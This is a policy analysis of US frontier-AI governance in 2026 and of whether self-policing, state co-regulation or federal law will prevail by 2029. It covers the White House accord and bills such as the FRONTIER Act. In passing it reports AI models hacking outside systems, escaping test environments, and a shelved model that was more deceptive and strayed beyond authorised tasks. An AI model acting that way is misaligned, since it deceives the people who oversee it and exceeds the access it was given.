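| Government-led development | The government | The government | The government | The government |

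Under co-regulation, unlike under a public pledge, companies can face legal penalties. A public authority has blocking power if it can stop a company from training or releasing a model. An agency with that power can only refuse what a company proposes, whereas in government-led development, officials decide what to build.

The government should count as having blocking power only if a law expressly covers frontier models or officials have stopped one. Presidents have broad emergency powers over trade and industry, and a government lawyer could probably argue that one of them applies to a model. If such an argument were enough, every developer would already be subject to blocking power.

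The ladder measures authority but is a poor indicator of safety. A company with a demanding internal policy may take more care than one that complies with a weak disclosure law.

Government intervention, in the sense of binding rules, begins with co-regulation. Some analysts use the term only when the government can block a release, because under co-regulation the company still decides what to release. Forecasts can differ widely depending on the definition. Someone who counts state disclosure laws will say that intervention has already happened, while someone who counts only a federal licensing agency may give intervention a few percent chance by 2029.

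### Four hard cases

The White House accord is a public pledge. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company leaders had drafted its principles, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary. Each company is to check itself with an internal team and an auditor it hires. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, and none of them lets an official stop a model.

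An analyst could still place the accord higher because the government's role in it has grown. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They are to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place a month later. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company breaks its pledge, but they set no penalty for doing so.

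A better argument for placing the accord on a higher rung is that officials could punish a company by other means. They could withhold contracts, or the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. Trump gave little sign of wanting the commission involved. Duball points out that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the commission. If the commission did win a case over a broken commitment, the accord would start to work like co-regulation. The signers also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. That sentence makes a later law more likely but does not change what the accord is now. A later law belongs in the tree as a separate event.

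A state law that makes companies publish and follow their own safety plans is co-regulation. California's SB 53 is the leading example. Analysts who classify rules by who writes them may consider this little more than self-policing, since a company can write an undemanding plan and revise it later, while those who focus on enforcement will call it intervention because the state's attorney general can sue a company that departs from its plan. For example, if a company breaks a promise not to release a model that fails a certain test, it now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. Analysts may also disagree about whether a single state's action counts as American regulation, although developers sell the same models nationwide.

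Voluntary government testing is harder to classify. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine new models before release. This arrangement belongs with public pledges, even though a public body does the checking, because a company can withdraw from the agreement and can release a model whatever the testers find.

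Whether the company is really free to withdraw depends on what else it wants from the government. Barnett and Scher compare AI companies that sell to the military with defence contractors, which run their own affairs but have to meet specific security requirements. If refusing a test meant losing federal contracts, the agreement would be close to co-regulation for any company that depends on them. If officials made passing the test a condition of release, they would have the power to block releases.

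The last case is an audit that the law requires and the company pays for. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to retain an outside auditor every year. This is co-regulation, but some people see it as self-policing because the company pays the auditor. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, lends that view some support with the example of organic food, where producers have been able to pick favourable auditors and enforcement is inconsistent. But listed American companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and few people would call financial reporting voluntary.

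More depends on who decides which auditors qualify and who can act on their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in formal qualifications, but the objection would apply equally to a statute that left those terms undefined. If a company could choose any auditor, set the scope and keep the report private, a legal duty to have an audit would add little to a pledge. At the other extreme, a law might bar the release of any model that an auditor refused to approve. The auditor would then be blocking releases on the government's behalf, regardless of who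 paid for the audit.

### Where published scenarios draw the line

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe four scenarios for the response to advanced AI. In the US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with limited government involvement, much as they do today. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI work and eventually agree to a global moratorium. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.

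Light-Touch differs from the National Project in that company executives and boards, rather than government officials, run AI development. Light-Touch is therefore very broad. It includes today's voluntary pledges, but among the measures that could reduce racing between companies under it, Barnett and Scher also list mandatory safety policies, government inspections, audits, central allocation of computing power and a limit on how many firms may operate. On the ladder, these measures run from co-regulation to something close to blocking power. If an analyst gives Light-Touch a probability of 80%, readers therefore learn almost nothing about whether Congress will pass a law.

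Such a broad category suits their purpose, which is to find a path that avoids human extinction. They favour a Halt and rate Light-Touch as high-risk for both misuse and loss of control over AI. They also doubt Light-Touch can last, because they find it hard to imagine governments staying uninvolved once AI affects national security. Their diagram shows how one scenario could lead to another, but it has no probabilities, and they assume the world avoids catastrophe at every step. They expect reality to mix the scenarios, so the four could not serve as mutually exclusive outcomes in a tree. None of the four is defined by what individual American states do.

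CFG built its five scenarios on two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The second variable doesn't measure government control, since a dominant actor can be a company, and a market with many developers can have strict rules or none. In the Big AI scenario, a few companies consolidate their hold on the market, and in one of its endings even governments can't challenge them. In another CFG ending, many developers compete, but a ban blocks open publication.

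CFG's fastest scenario includes a case that would be hard to place on any scale. An American president, worried about the leading company's growing power, asks it to release its best internal model to the public. In return, the administration offers government contracts and the removal of legal obstacles to adoption. The chief executive resists at first, then agrees. The president has no legal power to order the release, so it would count as a voluntary commitment on the ladder, although the government clearly influenced the decision. CFG's two variables also don't distinguish between federal and state action.

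Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, uses five dimensions that come closest to the ladder's four questions. They are private leadership or shared control, centralised or decentralised authority, robust or minimal enforcement, adaptive or enduring rules, and a broad or narrow range of concerns. Because the scheme treats leadership and enforcement separately, it can describe co-regulation. Organic food has private leadership, some public standards and minimal monitoring. In aviation, governments lead with substantial help from industry, and enforcement is robust.

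Schiff expects companies and experts to keep dominating AI governance but regards the future of enforcement as open. Schiff thinks much will depend on whether auditing and certification schemes are well designed. If that is right, some of the most important uncertainty concerns the middle ground between self-policing and government intervention, which Barnett and Scher put inside a single scenario.

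The dimensions also have gaps for anyone forecasting US regulation. Shared control includes a voice for civil society and the general public, so a new federal agency and a citizens' panel could both count as moves away from private leadership. No dimension separately measures the power to stop a model. The chapter focuses on global governance and covers subnational regulation only briefly, remarking that people less often think local bodies have the expertise to manage AI. In the United States, however, the only laws aimed at frontier models are state laws. The dimensions are also continuous, so an analyst would have to divide them into distinct outcomes before assigning probabilities.

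### Outcome classes for 2027 and 2028

To be usable, a set of outcomes must separate the middle rungs and distinguish federal from state action. The classes below do both, and they describe outcomes as of January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends. To classify an outcome, an analyst finds the highest rung that any American public authority has reached for frontier models by that date, then checks whether that authority is federal or state.

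| Outcome class | What is true on January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|
| Self-policing | No federal or state law imposes safety duties on frontier developers, who rely on their own policies and pledges |
| State co-regulation | At least one state requires disclosure or audits, with penalties, and the federal government does not |
| Federal co-regulation | Federal rules require disclosure, testing or audits, with penalties, but no public authority has blocking power |
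| Federal blocking power | A federal authority can stop the release or training of a frontier model |
| Government-led development | Federal officials direct the country's main effort to build frontier AI |
| Catch-all | Anything that fits none of the other classes |

By this test, the United States had state co-regulation in December 2026, even though federal policy relied on pledges. Moving to pure self-policing would require Congress, the courts or the states to remove the state laws without federal duties replacing them, as the failed 2025 moratorium would have done.

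The classes are defined by the regulation that results, regardless of how it was made. A binding federal audit requirement counts as federal co-regulation whether it comes from a statute or an agency regulation. A federal disclosure law also counts, whether or not it lets states set stricter requirements, although analysts who care about that difference can subdivide the class.

Besides far-reaching court judgments and safety conditions in military contracts, the catch-all branch could include a state gaining the power to block releases, or foreign sabotage holding back American developers when no American authority had tried to. A global halt would normally count as federal blocking power, because the United States would need legal authority to enforce it on its own companies.

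## Whether self-policing works and whether it can last

Anyone forecasting 2027 and 2028 has to judge separately whether the federal government's reliance on self-policing makes AI safer and whether that reliance will last, because politicians can keep a policy that fails or replace one that works. The two questions are still connected, since companies tend to take more care when they expect that carelessness would lead to a law.

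### The argument for self-policing

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, welcomed the White House accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu reported. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argued that self-regulation "offers the best prospect for sensible measures".

*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) takes its theory from the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised what he called the nirvana approach to policy, in which policymakers find a gap between the real world and an ideal one and conclude that the real world is inefficient. Demsetz thought they should compare the flawed market with an equally flawed government. Zhang, a legal scholar, doesn't oppose any particular AI rule, but wants anyone who proposes one to show that officials would do better than companies and to count what the rule would cost.

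Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposite view. He wrote in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "power does not regulate itself". To him, the question is whether democratic institutions or the companies that hold the power will write the rules.

Most of the dispute concerns four claims. One is that AI companies know the technology best. They have the training records, the computing power to run tests and many of the specialists. Zhang argues that government lacks this expertise, gathers and processes information poorly, and reacts too slowly to change. An official who licensed models might therefore make worse decisions than the developer would.

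But knowing about a danger doesn't give a company a reason to act on it. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company knew of the danger and did not act on it. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to make AI labs decide in the public interest, which expertise alone won't achieve. Legislatures can require companies to report incidents and can protect employees who come forward, as California did in SB 53, so officials need not lack such warnings, as a defender of self-policing could argue they would. The companies' expertise is a good reason to let them design safeguards, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide when the safeguards are good enough.

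Supporters also argue that rules on AI go out of date quickly. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". SB 1047, for example, would have identified dangerous models largely by how much computing power developers used to train them. Earlier in the month that Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-preview, which gave better answers by reasoning for longer before responding. A training threshold doesn't count the computing power a model uses while it reasons.

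Zhang also warns about rules that demand too much. China's 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit so many kinds of output that Zhang regards them as a zero-risk standard. Providers respond by making chatbots refuse more requests, and users lose useful answers.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by leaving the technical details to companies, as SB 53 does by letting developers update their own safety plans. Industry critics reply that fifty states could pass fifty versions of such a law, but that concern supports a single federal law much more than it supports having no law. Leaving the details to companies also lets them weaken their rules as quickly as they can improve them.

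### Reputation, liability and foreign rivals

According to Zhang, market forces push AI companies to keep reducing the risks of their systems voluntarily, but self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and the public wants it. In 2024, users noticed at once when Google's Gemini chatbot generated pictures of black Vikings and a woman as pope, and Google suspended the feature. But users can't see whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a thief could steal it from the company's servers. By Zhang's condition, companies' concern for their reputation should do least to reduce the dangers that frontier AI laws address.

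In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is less clear that this concern costs the companies money. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman evidently thought shareholder pressure could make those decisions harder, whereas the argument from market discipline depends on investors making companies more careful.

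The threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be careful, but it works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million to remove the danger, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society. The same gap appears whenever the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Compulsory insurance could narrow it, though that would itself be government intervention.

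False promises can also create legal risk. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer*, a response to the 2023 commitments, pointed out that if the Federal Trade Commission pursued a company over a broken pledge, the company's own testing records could be used as evidence. But without penalties or a watchdog, such promises are "nothing more than a handshake agreement", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self-regulatory fallacy with AI*. Both arguments imply that self-policing works better when a public authority backs it.

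The claim that delay would help foreign rivals has affected recent policy more than any other. In May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft executive order on frontier AI hours before the signing ceremony because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The version he later signed made model reviews voluntary, according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO got right*. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist", since researchers publish the knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power. Koonin applies this to rules on developing AI and considers rules on using it much more feasible.

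Competition also makes voluntary restraint harder. A company that delays a model for safety reasons loses ground to its American and Chinese rivals. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warned of a "race to the bottom" if there are no enforceable standards for everyone. A federal law would put American companies under the same rules, although it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The burden on developers would depend on what the law required. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, while waiting six months for a licence could lose a developer most of its lead.

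A more practical argument is that voluntary rules are the only ones available, which matters more for a forecast than whether they are the best policy. When California was debating SB 1047, CEPA's *A high-voltage vision to regulate AI* predicted that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a similar federal law, but that a self-regulatory model "could prove politically palatable". Congress has not passed such a law since.

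### How the threat of a law changes company behaviour

Companies often restrain themselves to prevent a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. Consumers then decide whether organising to demand regulation is worth the cost. If they organise, both sides lobby over how strict the regulation will be. Companies anticipate this, so they may restrain themselves just enough that consumers don't find it worthwhile to organise.

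In a simplified example with invented numbers, a law would require 100 units of safety, each costing the companies 1 and worth 1 to the public. A campaign for the law would have a 50% chance of succeeding, and the companies would spend 15 fighting it. If they adopted no safety measures voluntarily and fought the law, their expected cost would be 0.5 × 100 + 15, or 65.

| Cost of a campaign to the public | Voluntary safety needed to prevent it | What the companies do |
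|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Nothing, because there is no credible threat |
| 30 | 40 | Provide 40 units |
| 20 | 60 | Provide 60 units |
| 10 | 80 | Fight the campaign, because 80 units would cost more than 65 |

If a campaign costs 30, for example, 40 units are enough. The campaign could then win only 60 more, and a 50% chance of winning 60 is worth 30, so the public would gain nothing on average by campaigning.

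Voluntary restraint can leave both sides better off. In the same case, the companies pay 40 instead of an expected 65. The public gets 40 units for certain, while a campaign against companies that had done nothing would be worth only 0.5 × 100 − 30, or 20. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out when self-regulation benefits everyone in this way. But a stronger threat doesn't always produce more restraint. In this example, companies do better by fighting the law once a campaign becomes cheap enough.

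The economists tested the idea on American data about toxic chemical releases. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, since an organised public can campaign more easily. Companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater. This supports the model but doesn't prove it, because places with many conservationists may also have stricter local officials or more demanding customers.

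The timing of the White House accord fits the model. The companies signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when most of the public was worried about AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI systems went beyond their test environments. Those incidents could have made the companies more careful even without the prospect of a law, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether caution or the prospect of a law mattered more.

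In a scenario tree based on the model, the quality of self-policing depends on the probability of regulation. If companies conclude that Trump's veto rules out a strict federal law until 2029, they will have less reason to restrain themselves, although state legislatures could still threaten to regulate them. Good behaviour also may not show that no law is needed, since companies may be behaving well only because they expect one.

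### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

If voluntary restraint prevents a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. The best-known test of this problem comes from chemical manufacturing.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole industry, and American companies feared new laws. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Members promised to follow principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress to the association, which in the programme's early years did not require outside verification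 or expel members that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, also published in 2000. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, both before and after the programme began. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

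Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to maintain effective self-regulation without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and do little of what membership requires. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

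Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Even so, two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

The nuclear industry is a more encouraging case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced inspectors into plants and rates them. Plant owners see one another's ratings, and a poor one can raise insurance costs. In his study *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees gave the institute considerable credit for improving safety. But it had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down, so on the ladder this case combines self-policing with blocking power.

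Frontier AI is in some ways better suited to self-policing than the chemical industry, because six companies can watch one another more easily than well over a hundred can, and an accident at any of them would hurt them all. But King and Lenox could measure the programme's failure only because federal law required every plant to publish the same data each year. AI companies have no comparable national duty, so an outsider would find it much harder to tell which ones were keeping their promises.

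### What AI companies have done with their promises

The White House first collected safety promises from AI companies in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They made eight commitments, including testing their models inside and outside the company before release, protecting the models from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do and where they failed. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* criticised the document as vague on accountability, enforcement and deadlines. The commitments were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

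*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

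A company that scored zero may still have had good security and kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. But two years after the first signatures, the public couldn't tell whether most of the signatories had kept one of their most important promises, which is a problem with the commitments themselves.

A company can also weaken a promise by publishing late, without clearly breaking it. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, and it published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Google had described the release as experimental. The commitment covered "significant" public releases, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether an experimental release counted.

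In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training more capable models if its safety measures failed to keep up. Other developers later published similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

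Kaplan's reason may be sound. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, the world could be less safe. But the same reasoning makes a unilateral promise to pause least reliable when competition is fierce, which is also when companies have the most reason to cut corners. Such a promise is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure. Anthropic broke no law by changing its policy and faced no fine.

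OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. Shelving a finished model gives rivals an opening, so it is much stronger evidence of restraint than a published principle.

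Still, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It acted the day before its president went to the White House, when political pressure was unusually high. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode shows that a leading company will accept a delay of a month or two, but it is unknown whether it would accept a year's delay with a rival about to overtake it.

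### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company to set up four layers of control:

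1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
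4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The design resembles financial control in a large company, where managers keep the accounts, internal and external auditors check them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Its strength is that several groups with different jobs each have a chance to catch a problem. But in finance, public authorities set the accounting rules and can prosecute executives who lie about the results, while the accord has no penalty for a breach and no government enforcer. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore satisfy all four layers with controls that are easy to pass.

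The accord may also change less than the list suggests. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. To measure the accord's effect, an analyst would have to count only what companies did after signing that they would not have done anyway.

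The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they committed to the measures whether or not lawmakers later codify them. Supporters of self-policing can cite this commitment as proof that a law is unnecessary, while supporters of a law can treat the four layers as a first draft of one. Amodei, who has since published proposals for a federal law, called the accord only "a start". Trump told reporters that it "really is a form of protection".

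There was little evidence of compliance in early December, when the first deadline, for hiring auditors, was still weeks away. The companies' agreement to deadlines is a modest sign that they take the accord seriously. A better sign would be a company visibly changing its practices after an auditor's report criticises it.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. The accord would remain a public pledge if the board could only give advice, but federal policy would have moved beyond self-policing if the board could demand documents or stop a release.

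### Shared limits without an enforcer

A company that fears being overtaken might still accept a limit if its rivals accepted the same one. In November 2026 OpenAI published an essay on shared limits for frontier AI developers. Such limits address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, since no company would have to stop alone. But every company would still gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, and the essay did not provide for an enforcer.

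Game theory shows when such an agreement can hold. Suppose two companies each earn 10 per round if both respect a limit and 5 if neither does. A company that breaks the limit while the other respects it earns 15 in that round, but then neither trusts the other and both earn 5 in every later round. Breaking the limit therefore gains 5 now and loses 5 in each later round. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 5*d*/(1 − *d*). The agreement can hold when *d* is 0.5 or more, because these losses are then at least as large as the immediate gain of 5.

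The companies can thus keep the agreement without an enforcer if they care enough about the future and can see each other's breaches. Frontier AI may meet neither condition. A developer who believes that the next model could decide the race will care little about later rounds, so *d* will be low. A company can also train a model internally for months before anyone outside learns of it, which gives a cheater several profitable rounds before the others respond. Outside auditors could shorten that delay if the companies let them report breaches to the other signatories.

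Cooperation gets harder as more companies are involved, because a single company that refuses to join can ruin the agreement for the rest. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also be breaking American antitrust law, even if their motive is safety, and their lawyers would probably want assurance from the government first. Shared limits may therefore need government help long before anyone proposes a penalty.

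### When self-policing would persist or break

Federal self-policing could last until January 2029 because Trump and the Democratic leaders can't agree on a replacement. The industry also has political influence. The Straits Times reported that some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., which raises money to support Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

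Self-policing is more likely to last if it works well. If all six companies meet their deadlines, publish something about what the auditors find and occasionally delay a model, members of Congress will have less reason to spend time on a law. But self-policing could also last while getting worse. If the companies decide a federal law is impossible, they will feel less pressure to be careful, and they may meet the accord's requirements on paper while weakening the controls behind them.

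The system could collapse if one signatory openly abandoned the accord or released a model that its own auditor had criticised. The others would then have to accept a competitive disadvantage or lower their own standards, though they might also ask Congress to bind everyone. Companies that already follow a practice lose little when a law makes it compulsory, and they gain if the law forces a less careful rival to take on the same expense.

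The American electricity industry followed roughly this path. After a blackout in 1965, power companies created a council that wrote voluntary reliability standards. By the late 1990s, as competition between power companies grew, the council itself was asking Congress to make the standards mandatory. Congress did not act until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A 2005 law made the standards enforceable, with fines, and left an industry-funded body to write them under federal supervision. The voluntary system had lasted for decades despite known weaknesses, and much of its content survived in the co-regulation that replaced it.

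Federal officials could also end self-policing gradually, without a new law. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes how an administration that opposes AI regulation came to shape the industry by intervening in individual companies, with few published standards. If officials applied the same conditions to every developer and punished those that refused, the government would control the companies in practice, even if the White House still called the system voluntary.

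In the outcome classes for January 2029, continued federal self-policing would most likely count as state co-regulation, because SB 53 and similar state laws would still apply. A 70% chance that the accord remains the main federal policy therefore does not imply a 70% chance of the self-policing class. If the state laws had a 10% chance of disappearing while the accord remained the main federal policy, that case would add only 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%, to the self-policing class.

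## Paths through Congress to a federal AI law

Members of Congress proposed several laws on frontier AI in 2026 but passed none. Some of the proposals would still let a company decide for itself when to release a model, while others would let federal officials stop the release. Because the proposals differ so much, a probability for "a federal AI law" means little unless the analyst says which kind of law.

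### What the proposals would require

In March the White House released a legislative framework of high-level concepts. It covers children, creators, censorship, and communities that want a say over data centres, according to *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news analysis posted on the congressman's website. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill based on it, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

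Two proposals came from the Senate. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were drafting another bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published the text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) bases its account of the terms on what aides and others close to the talks told Reuters.

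| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Penalty | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Left to Congress | Protections for children and creators, limits on censorship, a local say over data centres | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | Overrides most state AI regulation |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, securing models and handling incidents | State attorneys general keep a role | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
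| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on new models and safety incidents; larger developers also publish a framework and hire auditors | Commerce Department, US attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
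| Warner's bill (July) | Models that could seriously endanger national or economic security, or public health or safety | Register the model and give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release | US attorney general | At least $100,000 a day | No override in the section on testing |
| Senate draft (September) | The most advanced models | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

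The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these, sets requirements in tiers. Any developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.

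The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would check whether the company follows its own plan, as an auditor does, and also judge whether the plan is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

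A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Most of the bill concerns disclosure and audits, but because of this power, its enactment would put the United States in the class of federal blocking power.

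The same section would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Trump could no longer improvise with older emergency powers for this purpose, but a member of his cabinet would gain clear authority to issue the orders.

The bill has weak points that could matter in a negotiation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions creates the official who would write the rules and license the verifiers. The bill also lets the official raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so the Commerce Department could not extend the duties to developers who learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

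Warner's bill would require less of companies and would amount to co-regulation. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, companies would have to let the government examine a model but would not need its approval or have to fix any problems it found. The minimum fine would total $36.5 million over a full year, which a large developer could easily afford, though a court could impose more. A company that missed the deadline could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access within seven days.

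The strictest bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is older than any of these. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a company would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme to deploy a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and a violation would cost $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

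### Preemption in exchange for safeguards

The White House and much of the industry want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, while most Democrats want binding safeguards. If Democrats control Congress while Trump is president, neither side can pass its preferred law alone, because Democrats won't bring a bill that only overrides state laws to a vote, and Trump can veto one that only adds safeguards.

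A simple model shows when Democrats might accept an override of state laws in exchange for federal safeguards. Suppose a bill's safeguards have a strictness between 0 and 10, and for each unit, Democrats gain 1 point and Trump and the industry lose 1. If the bill also overrides state laws, Trump and the industry gain 6 points and Democrats lose 4. Both sides then prefer a bill with a strictness between 4 and 6 to having no law. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what could make a deal possible or impossible.

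| Situation | Least strictness Democrats accept | Most strictness Trump and the industry accept | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Democrats expect a better law after the 2028 election, which is worth 3 to them now | 7 | 6 | None |
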